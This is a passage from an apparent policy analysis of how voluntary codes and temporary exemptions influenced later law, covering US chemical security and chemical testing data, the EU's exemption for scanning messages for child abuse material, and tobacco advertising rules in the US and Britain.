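On this point, the law was weaker than the voluntary code. Lobbying against official review explains this better than anchoring does, since lawmakers who simply started from the code would have kept the duty. The code may still have contributed indirectly by offering Congress a complete, workable system that did not depend on settling the dispute over processes.

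### What happened when the law lapsed

Congress renewed CFATS several times but never made it permanent. In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to extend it for two years. The motion to take up the bill was blocked in the Senate, where Senator Rand Paul called the programme a burden on business that duplicated other rules, and the authority expired on 28 July. The Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023) cites an earlier GAO review that gives him some support. The review found that six of eight other federal programmes overlapped with CFATS for certain plants, but also that the exemptions had left possible gaps.

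The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which ran the programme, could no longer inspect plants or make them report dangerous chemicals. It also could not enforce their existing security plans, including those based on an approved private programme, according to CISA's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) Authorization Inspections Fact Sheet*. The agency encouraged plants to keep up their security and offered them free advice and assessments through its voluntary ChemLock scheme.

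GAO's *Chemical Security*, published in September 2026, reports that voluntary measures have replaced little of the system that ended when the law lapsed. At that point, the law covered about 3,200 high-risk plants out of some 45,000 facilities with hazardous chemicals. CISA was continuously checking about 500,000 people with access to the high-risk plants against the government's terrorist watchlist. Firms cannot run these checks themselves because they do not have access to the list. Agency officials and the firms and associations that GAO interviewed all named the end of these checks as the most serious loss.

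GAO recommended that CISA find a way for plants to have their staff checked voluntarily, and CISA did not agree. The old checks had cost it about $500,000 a year, but officials said they could not predict how many plants would join a voluntary version. CISA's active staff supporting chemical security also fell from 214 in fiscal year 2024 to 52 in 2025, and the agency cut back ChemLock's on-site help.

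Some of the data collected under the law are gone too. Inspectors used to find faults such as unmonitored intrusion alarms and mislabelled chemicals, and CISA used their results to spot trends across the industry. CISA no longer keeps the old records in a form that GAO could readily examine. The Congressional Research Service had warned that CISA's voluntary advice would also suffer, because some of it was based on incident reports that the law required. A voluntary code had helped to create the law, but the later voluntary scheme depended partly on information that only the law could produce.

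ACC members still have to follow the security code, and von Knebel records updates to it in 2021 and 2022. But high-risk plants outside the association have lost most of their supervision, and those plants were the reason Durbin gave for wanting a law.

### Volunteered data on the safety of chemicals

The industry also contributed information about the chemicals themselves. Under the US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had to write a rule to require tests of a chemical already on the market. It first had to find that the chemical might pose an unreasonable risk, or that firms made a great deal of it and exposure or releases were substantial. The agency often needed data on the chemical to make either finding.

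In 1998 the EPA reviewed the roughly 2,800 chemicals that firms made in or imported into the United States in amounts of at least a million pounds a year. It found that 43% had no publicly available screening data on matters such as toxicity, effects on reproduction and breakdown in the environment, and only 7% had a full set. The same year the agency, the Environmental Defense Fund and the industry's trade association launched the High Production Volume Challenge. A firm or group of firms volunteered to "sponsor" a chemical, summarised the existing studies, published a plan to fill the gaps and paid for any new tests. To avoid unnecessary testing, sponsors could group similar chemicals and use results from one to estimate the properties of another.

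Firms sponsored more than 2,200 chemicals in this programme or a parallel international one. For chemicals without a sponsor, the EPA planned to use its power to write testing rules. It proposed a rule for 37 of them in December 2000, but the final version, completed in March 2006, covered only 17. The voluntary programme was very productive by comparison, even allowing for late or incomplete submissions.

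The European Union chose compulsion in December 2006 with a regulation known as REACH, for the registration, evaluation, authorisation and restriction of chemicals. The US Congress reformed its own law only in June 2016. The three arrangements differ in what they demand and from whom:

| | US voluntary programme (1998) | REACH (2006) | US reform (2016) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | At least a million pounds a year in total (about 454 tonnes) | At least one tonne a year per manufacturer or importer | Those for which the EPA needs information |
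| Data | A basic screening set | A set that grows with the tonnage | Whatever tests the EPA requires for a particular purpose |
| Who must act first | A firm that volunteers | Every manufacturer or importer | The EPA |
| If data are missing | The EPA can try to write a testing rule | The firm may not sell the chemical | The EPA can order tests |

REACH phased in registration of existing chemicals between 2010 and 2018, beginning with the largest volumes and some of the most hazardous substances. It moved the burden from the regulator to the firm, under the principle "no data, no market". The American reform changed less. It lets the EPA order tests without first finding that a chemical may be dangerous, for example when the agency needs them to evaluate the chemical's risks. But Congress did not require a minimum set of data for every chemical, and it barred the EPA from using its new power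 to order tests for setting priorities to establish one. The reform therefore did not codify the common minimum that the voluntary programme had asked for.

The timing partly supports the view that volunteered data delayed an American law. Congress acted 18 years after the programme began, and for the first several years both the industry and the EPA could say that the gaps were already being filled. In Fleckinger and Glachant's model, a regulator has less reason to push for a law when firms have already done part of the work, and the same could be true of data. However, the 1976 law had been hard to use for two decades before any firm volunteered, and Congress had not fixed it in that time.

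Europe is the more useful comparison because chemical firms there took part in the international version of the programme, which also began in 1998, and the EU still adopted a far more demanding law eight years later. The programme evidently did not stop governments from requiring testing where they wanted it. It also did not lead Congress to require a common minimum set of data, although American firms had shown they could supply one for thousands of chemicals.

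The data were more useful once a law existed. REACH requires firms to gather existing studies before doing new tests, so a firm that had sponsored a chemical began with part of its registration file complete. This lowered the cost of complying, which may have softened some firms' resistance, but there is no clear sign that it changed any government's vote. In the United States, the EPA can order missing tests, but it also needs money and staff to evaluate the results. The 2016 reform let it charge firms fees for part of this work, but that authority, like the chemical security programme, was temporary. Congress extended it in September 2026 in a stopgap spending law (Bergeson, 2026, *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority*).

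## How temporary rules set the starting point for permanent law: online child safety

Governments have used two kinds of temporary rule to protect children online. Britain wrote a voluntary code for technology firms while it prepared a law. The European Union suspended a privacy rule for a fixed period so that firms could keep scanning messages for child sexual abuse. This exemption lapsed in April 2026 and was restored in July, unlike the American chemical security programme, which lapsed in 2023 and was never restored. In early December 2026 the EU was still negotiating the permanent law meant to replace the exemption.

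### From voluntary principles to a British code

In March 2020 the governments of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States published eleven Voluntary Principles to Counter Online Child Sexual Exploitation and Abuse, after consulting Facebook, Google, Microsoft, Roblox, Snap and Twitter. Each principle describes something companies "seek to" do, such as keeping known abuse images off their services, finding new ones, or detecting grooming, in which an adult approaches a child online in order to abuse them. The principles contain no deadlines, targets or penalties.

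The British government built on them in an interim code of practice published in December 2020. The code gave firms more detailed guidance but was also voluntary. The government meant it to fill the gap until a regulator could issue codes under a new law. Parliament passed that law, the Online Safety Act, in October 2023. Ofcom published its first codes on illegal content in December 2024, and the duties they support took effect in March 2025.

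The Online Safety Act requires firms to assess and reduce the risk of illegal content on their services. A firm that takes the measures in Ofcom's code counts as complying, but it may use other measures if they also meet the duty. Ofcom can fine a firm that fails to comply up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

Matching images against known abuse material is the measure that is easiest to trace from the principles to the code. Organisations such as the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, keep lists of hashes, digital fingerprints of images that trained staff have confirmed as abuse. A service computes the hash of each uploaded image and compares it with the list. A perceptual hash still matches if someone has resized or slightly edited the image.

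The principles asked companies in general terms to keep known material off their services. Ofcom's code specifies the technique and which services should use it:

- services with more than seven million monthly UK users and at least a medium risk of hosting such images;
- other services with more than 700,000 monthly UK users and a high risk;
- file-storage and file-sharing services with a high risk, whatever their size.

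The code also calls for people to review a suitable proportion of the matches. These details make the measure enforceable, but the thresholds leave out many services that the principles addressed.

The biggest omission is private messages. The principles did not distinguish between public posts and private communication, but the Act bars Ofcom from recommending in a code that firms use such technology to analyse private content. Ofcom can instead order an individual firm to use accredited technology on private messages, after obtaining an expert's report. In September 2023 a minister told the House of Lords that Ofcom could issue such an order only where it was technically feasible. This reassured companies that offer end-to-end encryption, which allows only the sender and the recipient to read a message.

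Other measures changed more:

| | Voluntary principles (2020) | Ofcom's first codes (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Known images | Seek to keep them off services | Match public uploads against a hash list, above certain levels of size and risk |
| New images | Seek to identify them | No automated detection |
| Grooming | Seek to identify and combat it | Default settings that make it harder for strangers to contact children |
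| Livestreamed abuse | Seek to identify and combat it | No measure specific to livestreams |
| Search engines | Seek to keep abuse material out of results | Remove listed web addresses; the largest also show warnings |

Ofcom replaced an aim on grooming with a design rule. Services where grooming is a risk should not suggest children's accounts to strangers, let strangers send children direct messages, or display children's locations by default. A regulator can check these settings far more easily than it can judge whether a firm has tried hard enough to identify groomers.

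Ofcom initially left out automated detection of new images, which is harder than matching known ones because software has to determine what an unfamiliar picture shows. In June 2025 it proposed adding this detection, along with protections for children who livestream. The voluntary text had named both problems five years before Ofcom proposed these specific measures.

The voluntary measures probably did not anchor the British law. The government had already proposed a statutory duty of care, with a code on child sexual abuse, in a white paper of April 2019, almost a year before the five governments published their principles. Hash matching is older still, since Microsoft introduced its PhotoDNA system in 2009. The principles and the code probably resemble each other because officials drew on the same existing practice for both. The interim code previewed a law the government had already decided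 to pass, and it had no expiry date to put pressure on anyone.

### Why scanning messages needed an exemption

A 2002 European Union directive protects the confidentiality of electronic communications. For years it covered telephone companies but not most webmail and messaging services, some of which scanned their users' messages for abuse material. On 21 December 2020, a new telecommunications code extended the directive to these services, which left their scanning without a clear legal basis.

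After Facebook stopped scanning private messages in the EU, reports of abuse material concerning the EU fell by 58% over the next 18 weeks, according to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American organisation that collects these reports from firms.

In July 2021 the EU adopted a temporary exemption from the directive. It allowed, but did not require, firms to scan for known images, new images and grooming. Lawmakers expected to have a permanent law by August 2024, when the exemption was due to end. They did not, so they extended it to 3 April 2026. Few firms have used it. *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026) lists Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and Yubo.

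The European Commission proposed the permanent law in May 2022. Critics call it "chat control", a name they often also use for the temporary exemption. Under the proposal, a court or independent authority could issue a detection order forcing a service with a significant risk of abuse to scan its users' content. An order could last up to two years, or one year for grooming, and could cover encrypted messages. The proposal would also have repealed the temporary exemption, so firms would no longer have decided for themselves whether to scan private messages.

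Parliament's position, adopted in November 2023, kept detection orders, but only as a last resort, for a limited time and with a judicial authority's approval. The Council adopted its text on 26 November 2025. It contained no detection orders and would make the permission for voluntary scanning permanent. Tsai's *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate* (2025), a running collection of press excerpts, quotes a critic who argued that the Council's text would indirectly pressure services to scan, because it would treat them better or worse depending on whether they agreed to.

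The main differences between the exemption and the three proposals are these:

| | Temporary exemption (2021) | Commission (2022) | Council (2025) | Parliament (in the 2026 talks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides whether to scan | The firm | A court or independent authority | The firm | A judge |
| Whose private messages | Any user's | Any user's | Any user's | Suspects' |
| What firms look for | Known and new images, grooming | The same | The same | Known images |
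| How long the rule lasts | Until a fixed date | Permanently | Permanently | Permanently |

The Council's column matches that of the exemption in every row except the last.

### The exemption lapses and returns

By early 2026 the exemption was about to expire again, and the Commission had proposed extending it for two more years. On 11 March Parliament voted by 458 to 103, with 63 abstentions, for a shorter and narrower extension. According to the European Parliament's *Child sexual abuse online* (2026), this extension would have lasted until 3 August 2027 and covered only images already identified or flagged. Firms could have scanned only the messages of users or groups whom a judicial authority reasonably suspected of a connection with such material, and could not have scanned end-to-end encrypted messages.

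Talks with the Council failed, and on 26 March Parliament rejected the extension by 311 votes to 228, with 92 abstentions. Support had halved in 15 days. The totals do not show why, but a narrowed bill can lose the votes of members who want no scanning as well as those who want more.

The exemption expired after 3 April. In 2020 Facebook stopped scanning when the law changed, but this time several large firms continued scanning. Meister (2026), in *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase*, considered this illegal from April at the latest.

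In June Parliament's president, Roberta Metsola, asked the Council to approve the extension that Parliament had rejected. Diplomats told Politico that this was "without precedent", according to one of Tsai's excerpts. The Council adopted its position on 2 July, and the bill returned to Parliament for a second reading.

In March, a simple majority of the votes cast was enough to reject the bill, but at second reading the Council's text stands unless an absolute majority of all members, 361 of 720, votes to reject or amend it. *EU Parliament greenlights Chat Control 1.0* (Breyer, 2026) reports that on 9 July, 314 members voted to reject the bill, 276 voted against rejection, and 17 abstained. The bill therefore survived, even though its opponents had three more votes than when they defeated it in March.

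An amendment to limit scanning to suspects identified by a judicial authority failed in the same way. Members supported it by 322 to 255, but it needed 361 votes. Parliament did pass an amendment that excluded encrypted communications. Breyer, a former Pirate Party member of the European Parliament who campaigns against scanning, called it symbolic because firms do not scan those messages anyway. Stan (2026) found in *EU Parliament revives child-abuse scanning bill* that the amendment satisfied neither side.

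The member states accepted the amended text on 23 July, according to Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026). Voluntary scanning is now legal until 3 April 2028.

### The autumn negotiations

Meanwhile, the three institutions were negotiating the permanent law in meetings called trilogues. By June they had provisionally agreed to leave encrypted content out of it. They also agree on much of how the law should treat public content, such as images on social media.

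The sixth trilogue, on 29 September, ended without agreement on private messages. *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins* (Rudl, 2026) describes a compromise proposal in which firms that scan would need "search plans", apparently documents describing their technology and safeguards against errors. Scanning could be aimed at "specific parts" of a service or, where possible, at individual users. Germany's negotiators rejected the idea before the meeting because they did not know what a search plan was.

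In October the Irish government, which was chairing the Council, acknowledged that it had no mandate to accept Parliament's model of targeted orders for private messages. Alexandersson (2026) explains in *Chat Control 2* that some states opposed orders against specific users, while others opposed any order that would lead to indiscriminate scanning. The Irish government thought some states might accept search plans and later reviews, as long as the rules did not hinder or delay voluntary scanning.

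*Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* (2026), an overview by a privacy group, summarises a German diplomatic cable of 18 November on how far the governments wanted scanning to go. It reports that at least nine countries wanted firms to be free to look for known images, new images and grooming. Several others wanted scanning limited to known and new images, and some wanted it limited to known images. France and Hungary treated grooming as a red line.

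The talks then turned into a dispute about who should negotiate. The presidency had reached compromises with Parliament's lead negotiator, the Spanish conservative Javier Zarzalejos, but the other political groups' negotiators rejected them. *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (Rudl, 2026) reports that the cable shows Ireland was considering taking the matter to the groups' leaders instead. Ireland denied contacting them.

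A new Irish proposal, leaked on 1 December, combined permanent voluntary scanning with detection orders wider than Parliament wanted. Konstantin Macher of Digitale Gesellschaft, a German civil rights group, told Reuter that the proposal was no compromise because it added detection orders to mass surveillance, when the dispute was about which of the two to have. The same day, *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (Breyer, 2026) publicised an open letter in which nearly 600 scientists urged the EU to abandon indiscriminate scanning.

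The states' ambassadors met on 2 December to discuss a new negotiating mandate. Reuter, writing that afternoon, reported no decision and thought a deal between the institutions at the trilogue planned for 8 December was far from certain. That trilogue had not taken place as of 5 December 2026.

### Bargaining against a renewal

If the talks fail, the exemption stays in force until April 2028, which makes it the reversion point. Neither side has a reason to accept a permanent law it likes less than the exemption followed by whatever it expects to come next.

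Suppose the law can permit any level of scanning from 0 (none) to 10. In this invented example, the Council prefers 7, the level of the exemption, and Parliament prefers 3. Each side's loss is the distance between the outcome and its preferred level.

If both sides expect the exemption to expire for good, failing to agree results in 0. The Council would lose 7 and Parliament would lose 3, so the Council would accept anything above 0 and Parliament anything up to 6. If both are certain the exemption will be renewed, failing to agree results in 7. The Council then has no reason to accept less than 7, and Parliament would accept no more than 7.

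| Chance of renewal if talks fail | Lowest level the Council accepts | Highest level Parliament accepts | Middle of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| 50% | 3.5 | 6.5 | 5 |
| 100% | 7 | 7 | 7 |

As renewal becomes more likely, the range of possible deals narrows and moves towards the exemption, even though neither side has changed its mind about what the law should contain. This differs from anchoring, although both lead to a permanent law that resembles the temporary one.

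An expiry date puts pressure on the side that would lose more if the rules lapsed. In the example, that side is the Council, which would lose 7 while Parliament would lose 3. Parliament could use this pressure in March 2026, when it offered a narrower extension that the Council refused. It had much less leverage after July, because the Council could wait until 2028. The second-reading vote also showed that a majority of those voting could oppose a renewal without stopping it. Governments that want broad scanning may now reasonably expect to win the next renewal too.

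That expectation may prove wrong. Renewal in July depended on an unusual procedure, and Parliament's members may try to prevent a repeat. According to Alexandersson, firms that use the exemption must also publish figures on matches, error rates and false positives from 1 February 2027, and the Commission must present an evaluation in February 2028, two months before the exemption ends. High error rates would make another extension harder to defend.

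The firms weakened the deadline further by continuing to scan in April. A date on which scanning becomes illegal puts little pressure on supporters of scanning if firms keep doing it anyway. In the example, if everyone expected firms to continue at level 5 after the exemption expired, the Council would refuse any deal below 5, even with no prospect of renewal. By contrast, when Facebook stopped scanning in December 2020, the fall in reports gave lawmakers an urgent reason to pass the exemption.

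Ireland's presidency of the Council ends on 31 December, which sets another deadline. *Child abuse campaigners call on Ireland to finalise EU law* (O'Keeffe, 2026) reports that the IWF told the Irish government that children's safety was at risk unless it reached agreement "without delay". A source in Brussels told Alexandersson (2026), in *Chat Control*, that Lithuania, which takes over in January, does not intend to spend energy on the file. The same source said the Council was discussing whether to give up on the wider law if it could make the exemption permanent. A single unnamed source is weak evidence, but a government would behave this way if it preferred keeping the exemption to any deal Parliament would accept.

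### Permanent permission, compulsory detection or a judge's order

Supporters of permanent voluntary scanning argue that it already works. The IWF considers matching known images effective and protective of privacy, and a coalition of children's rights groups wants a permanent legal basis that also covers grooming. The Commission's representative told the member states that legal uncertainty keeps some firms from searching at scale across the EU. A permanent rule would remove that uncertainty and the need to win a vote every two years. Because scanning would remain voluntary, services that object to it could decline. Meister names the German hosting company Hetzner and the email provider Posteo among the firms that mandatory orders could affect.

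Governments also worry about how many cases firms would miss under a narrower rule. According to Rudl, the Council insists that detections should not fall below the level that voluntary scanning achieves now. That concern is reasonable, but the number of detections does not show how many were correct or how many led to a child's rescue. Spain's representative said that Spanish organisations had found more than 1,000 abuse videos on TikTok. TikTok is mainly a public platform, so the example is a stronger argument for scanning public content, which hardly anyone in the talks opposes, than for scanning private messages.

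The main objection is legal. The German Bar Association argues that suspicionless mass surveillance does not become lawful just because firms carry it out voluntarily. The Council's own legal service also considers general searches of private communication unlawful. According to Meister, it rejected a compromise text in 2026, although it saw no problem with voluntary scanning of public content. This is a problem for the Council because a permanent law that a court strikes down would protect children for less time than a narrower law that survives.

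The first argument for mandatory detection is that it could cover firms that do not scan voluntarily. When the Commission presented its proposal in 2022, it pointed out that a single company had sent up to 95% of the reports of child sexual abuse received in 2020. An offender can avoid voluntary scanning by choosing a service that does none, much as polluting firms could stay out of Responsible Care. Firms that do scan can also stop for commercial reasons. With a detection order, a public authority would at least make the decision and have to justify it.

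But the technology's weaknesses matter more when scanning is mandatory. If a service that chose to scan wrongly flags a family photograph, the user can switch to another service, but there might be no alternative if all risky services were ordered to scan. The Commission's original proposal also covered encrypted messages, which firms could have scanned only by checking them on the user's device before encryption. Parliament and eventually the Council rejected this.

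Parliament agrees with the Commission that an authority should be able to order an unwilling firm to scan, but disagrees about whom to scan. Its negotiators want a judge to approve each search, and want searches limited to specific users and known material. Birgit Sippel, the German Social Democrat who led Parliament's work on the extension, argued that a narrow rule would "withstand judicial scrutiny". Markéta Gregorová, who negotiates for the Greens, told Rudl that any text permitting mass surveillance would fail in court.

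The governments doubt that this would work. If the police already suspect someone, they can request that person's data from the provider and examine it themselves. Scanning is most useful for finding offenders whom nobody suspects, and requiring suspicion first loses most of that benefit. Parliament's March version partly answered this objection by letting firms check material that users or specialist organisations had flagged, and by allowing searches of suspected groups as well as individuals. It would still probably have led to fewer detections than the exemption does.

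The positions are closer than the public dispute suggests. According to a Council document from July, Parliament could accept detection orders alongside voluntary searches, as long as the orders targeted specific people and had the necessary safeguards. Most of the remaining disagreement is about how specific that targeting has to be.

### What the Council took from the exemption

Opposition to mandatory scanning is enough to explain why the Council dropped detection orders. Most EU laws need the support of 55% of member states, representing 65% of the population, so a few large countries can block a text that most governments support. Germany ruled out suspicionless scanning in 2025, though a coalition of German campaign groups complains that its interior ministry has since pushed for voluntary suspicionless scanning. In October 2026 Alexandersson reported that a majority of governments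 still seemed to favour mandatory scanning. If so, the Council dropped mandatory scanning because it could not get the text passed, not because the exemption had persuaded governments that voluntary scanning was better.

The timing is also evidence against a simple anchoring effect. Less than a year after the exemption took effect, the Commission proposed to repeal it and replace voluntary scanning with orders to scan. The Council then spent more than three years working on versions of that plan. If the exemption had been everyone's starting point, the institutions would have discussed making it permanent from the beginning.

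The Council replaced orders with a continuation of the existing permission, keeping the same freedom for firms and the same three kinds of content. Opposition to orders does not explain this choice, since the Council could also have let scanning end, adopted Parliament's targeted model or written a new permission with stricter conditions. The exemption made continuation the easiest choice, because firms already had the systems, police forces already received the reports, and a legal text already existed. The Council's demand that detections should not fall below their present level also depends on the exemption, because without it firms would be doing much less lawful scanning to use as a benchmark.

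The scope of the Council's text has a rival explanation too, since some firms scanned messages long before 2021 and governments such as France's would probably have wanted broad scanning whatever the temporary rule contained. But the exemption kept the practice going. If lawmakers had not passed it, and other firms had stopped scanning as Facebook did, a Council that rejected mandatory scanning in 2025 would have had to vote to restart the scanning of private messages, which is harder to defend than voting to continue it. The exemption therefore probably anchored the text's scope, while opposition among the member states kept scanning voluntary.

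The treatment of encryption suggests a limit to this anchoring. Since July the exemption has expressly excluded end-to-end encrypted messages. Reuter reports a warning from the German Bar Association that the Irish proposal for the permanent law would remove this explicit protection from the rules on voluntary scanning, which could allow firms to check messages on users' devices before encryption. The Irish presidency appears to want the permanent law to allow at least as much scanning as the exemption does, while treating the exemption's safeguards as negotiable.

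## How failed promises lead to stricter or weaker law: tobacco advertising

Cigarette makers in the United States and Britain promised to restrain their advertising before any law required it. In both countries, critics soon had evidence that the promises weren't working. Britain banned nearly all tobacco advertising in 2002, 31 years after its first voluntary agreement. The US Congress passed a law little more than a year after the American industry adopted its code, but that law was weaker than a rule the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had already written.

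### The American code

In mid-1963 the Tobacco Institute, the industry's trade body, advised companies not to aim their advertising at young people. In August a Lucky Strike campaign claimed that the brand separated "the men from the boys -- but not from the girls". *Decision and Aftermath* (Pontius, 1966), a history of the industry's self-regulation, describes the outcry that followed. Senator Maurine Neuberger concluded that self-regulation was unlikely to work unless the government regulated too.

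In January 1964 a committee led by the Surgeon General, the federal government's chief public health doctor, reported that smoking was a serious health hazard. The FTC proposed compulsory warnings the same month. That spring, nine manufacturers announced a Cigarette Advertising Code, which Time magazine called "a clear attempt to forestall, or at least to soften" the FTC's controls. Under the code:

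- advertisements could not appear in programmes or publications aimed mainly at people under 21, or in school and college media;
- smokers shown in advertisements had to be at least 25 and look it;
- athletes could not appear as smokers, and celebrities with a special appeal to the young could not give testimonials;
- advertisements could not present smoking as essential to success or sexual attraction;
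- health claims needed the approval of an independent administrator.

The administrator, a former governor of New Jersey, also had to approve advertisements before they ran and could fine a firm up to $100,000 per violation. As written, these rules were much stricter than Responsible Care's.

Pontius found two years later that the code had not changed the main thrust of cigarette advertising. Richards, Tye and Fischer, in *The tobacco industry's code of advertising in the United States* (1996), concluded that firms had regularly violated both the letter and the spirit of its main provisions. The industry quietly dismantled the enforcement system soon after adopting the code and omitted it from the 1990 revision. Even so, the industry still cited the code as a reason why further regulation was unnecessary.

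Even a promise that firms keep can harm the public. *Cigarette Advertising, Health Information and Regulation Before 1970* (Calfee, 1985), an FTC staff paper, argues that health claims hurt the industry as a whole, because a firm that called its brand less harmful reminded smokers that all cigarettes were dangerous. Between 1957 and 1960, firms competed by advertising low tar and nicotine, and average levels in the cigarettes they sold fell by more than a third. The FTC then negotiated a voluntary agreement to end such advertising, and the decline slowed. Calfee's account suggests that the 1964 code's limits on health claims partly served the manufacturers' interests.

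### The rule that Congress replaced

In June 1964 the FTC decided to require warnings from 1965. The Schaffer Library of Drug Policy reproduces its suggested wording, which can be set beside the warnings in U.S. Congress' *Federal Cigarette Labeling and Advertising Act* (1965) and U.S. Congress' *Public Health Cigarette Smoking Act of 1969* (1970):

| | FTC rule (1964) | Act of 1965 | Act of 1970 |
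|---|---|---|---|
| Description of smoking | "Dangerous to Health" | "May Be Hazardous to Your Health" | "Dangerous to Your Health", as determined by the Surgeon General |
| Mention of death or disease | Possible death from cancer and other diseases | None | None |
| Warning on packs | Required | Required | Required |
| Warning in advertisements | Required | No authority could require one before July 1969 | States could not require one, and the FTC had to wait |

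The 1965 act weakened the FTC's warning by describing smoking as a possible hazard rather than a danger, leaving out death and cancer, and requiring the warning only on packs. It also barred anyone, including the FTC and the states, from requiring a different health statement on packs or any health statement in advertisements for correctly labelled cigarettes. This was an early use of federal preemption, which is now at issue in AI law. One of the act's stated aims was to protect commerce from "diverse, nonuniform, and confusing" rules. The maximum fine for violating the act was $10,000, a tenth of what the industry's own administrator could impose.

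The FTC's rule is unusually good evidence of what the law would otherwise have been, because the agency had finished it and set a starting date. But a court might have struck the rule down, and Congress declined to say whether the FTC had the power to issue such rules.

It is harder to tell how much the code contributed to the weaker law. According to EBSCO, a reference publisher, the industry meant the code to show Congress that it was willing to regulate itself and that the FTC stood in the way. Congress then did not require warnings in advertising, the subject of the code. But it wrote none of the code's terms into the act, so this was neither codification nor anchoring. In Friedman's article for History.com, the historian Sarah Milov says the industry wanted Congress to regulate it because it expected lawmakers to protect its interests. Legislators from tobacco states had reason to protect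 those interests with or without a code.

### Leaving television and radio

The restrictions on advertising rules were due to expire on 1 July 1969, which gave Congress a deadline. The deadline also put pressure on the industry, because the FTC and the states could then require warnings in advertisements again. Until that date, the FTC had to report to Congress every year on how well the labels worked and how firms were advertising, so Congress received regular evidence.

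In 1969 the industry offered to stop advertising on television and radio if Congress gave the companies antitrust immunity for withdrawing together. The companies also had another reason to withdraw, because since 1967 federal regulators had required stations that carried cigarette commercials to broadcast anti-smoking messages, and removing the commercials would end that obligation.

The act President Nixon signed in April 1970 banned cigarette advertising on television and radio after 1 January 1971 and strengthened the warning on packs. But it barred states and cities from imposing any health-based "requirement or prohibition" on cigarette advertising, and backdated this to the day the earlier restrictions expired. The FTC could not act on its pending advertising rule until July 1971, and then had to give Congress six months' notice before a rule took effect.

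The broadcasting ban looks more like a bargain than a punishment for breaking the code. It went well beyond the code, which had kept advertisements out of only those programmes meant for young people, but the industry had offered to give up broadcasting. In return, the industry gained lasting protection from state rules on print and poster advertising. Calfee notes that a 1972 settlement between the FTC and the six largest manufacturers brought warnings into advertisements, about seven years later than the FTC had planned. More specific warnings followed only in 1985.

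### The British agreements

The British government banned cigarette advertising on television in 1965, using powers it already had. For other advertising, it chose to negotiate. *Key dates in tobacco regulation*, a chronology by the campaign group Action on Smoking and Health (ASH), describes the first agreement, from 1971. Packs had to carry the warning "Smoking can damage your health", but press and poster advertisements only had to mention that packs carried a warning.

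In 1972 MPs voted by 132 to 73 for a ban on cigarette advertising, but the government only extended the agreement. It and the industry kept renegotiating the terms over the next two decades:

| Year | Main additions |
|---|---|
| 1977 | No advertising of high-tar brands |
| 1980 | Poster spending cut by 30%; firms to avoid posters within view of schools |
| 1982 | Poster spending cut by 50%; warnings on larger displays in shops |
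| 1986 | No advertising in cinemas or in magazines for young women |
| 1991 | Less advertising in shops; no posters visible from playgrounds |
| 1994 | Poster spending limit cut by 40%; no posters within 200 metres of school entrances; permanent shop-front advertising to end by 1996 |

Some of these concessions did the industry little harm. Cairney, Studlar and Mamudu (2012) point out in *The UK*, a chapter of their book *Global Tobacco Control*, that high-tar brands were already losing market share when firms agreed to stop advertising them. Limits on spending also favoured companies with well-established brands.

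Tobacco companies could get around the television advertising ban by sponsoring sport. A separate agreement covered sponsorship, and its 1982 version let firms raise prize money to £6 million. That year Martina Navratilova wore clothing with the logo of the cigarette brand Kim at Wimbledon, and the manufacturer apologised to the government. In June 1983 an MP told the Commons that tobacco companies sponsored 66 sports and that television had shown 265 hours of cigarette-sponsored sport the year before (Hansard, 1983).

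By 1986 the sports minister admitted "considerable concern" about this exposure (Hansard 1986). The next agreement reduced spending and excluded events that appealed mainly to spectators under 18. Cairney and colleagues list it as a ban on sports sponsorship, but the minister announced only limits (Hansard 1987). In 1992 government policy was still that sport should benefit from tobacco money (Hansard 1992).

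### How a broken promise becomes an argument for a law

The promise about schools shows how failure can strengthen the case for a law. Before 1980, critics of a cigarette poster opposite a school had to argue that it was harmful. Afterwards, they could point out that the industry had agreed to avoid such sites.

Critics could then check whether firms met it. In 1994 Kevin Barron, a Labour MP with a bill to ban tobacco advertising, told the Commons that a London doctor had photographed breaches at more than two thirds of the schools in a survey. Those schools may not have been typical of the country, but the photographs were much harder to dismiss than a general complaint about advertising.

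Such evidence made it harder to argue that a law was unnecessary. In April 1991 a minister, Peter Lloyd, had asked the Commons to remove a clause on shop-front advertising from a bill, arguing that the industry had "always" honoured the voluntary agreements (Hansard, 1991). By May 1994 a health minister, Tom Sackville, conceded that parts of the current agreement were unsatisfactory or needed improvement (Hansard, 1994).

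But Sackville was announcing a new agreement, not a law. A breach can be used to argue for better monitoring, and he promised more money for that. In the 1991 debate, voluntary agreements clearly forestalled a legal duty when a minister used them as a reason to take it out of a bill. Firms did not promise to remove all permanent shop-front advertising until three years later.

The case for a law is stronger when evidence shows that a promise would not work even if firms kept it. Roger Sims, a Conservative MP, asked Sackville why the government restricted tobacco advertising if advertising did not increase smoking, and why it allowed any if advertising did. Sackville answered that banning advertisements for a legal product would be wrong, and that restrictions should be proportionate to the evidence.

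In 2002 the Labour health secretary, Alan Milburn, made the same kind of argument as Sims when he introduced the government's ban. According to Hansard's *Tobacco Advertising and Promotion Bill*, he said that keeping billboards 100 metres from schools was practically worthless because children also live, play and shop elsewhere. The 1994 agreement had specified 200 metres, but his objection applies to either distance, and better monitoring could not have solved the problem.

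Sackville had also claimed that companies would respect the spirit of an agreement but look for loopholes in a ban. The UK's *Tobacco Advertising and Promotion Act 2002* reduced that risk by covering any advertisement whose purpose or effect is to promote a tobacco product, so a firm cannot escape the ban just by showing that it meant to promote something else.

### Why Britain took three decades

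Each failure could lead to another agreement, and by Barron's count the 1994 renegotiation was the eleventh. The government had signed these agreements, so a minister who called the system a failure was criticising the government's own work. The industry also had a say in who supervised it. Hansard records that in 1991 the government appointed a new chairman of the monitoring committee with the industry's agreement. Three years later, an MP was still asking for the committee's work to be opened to the public.

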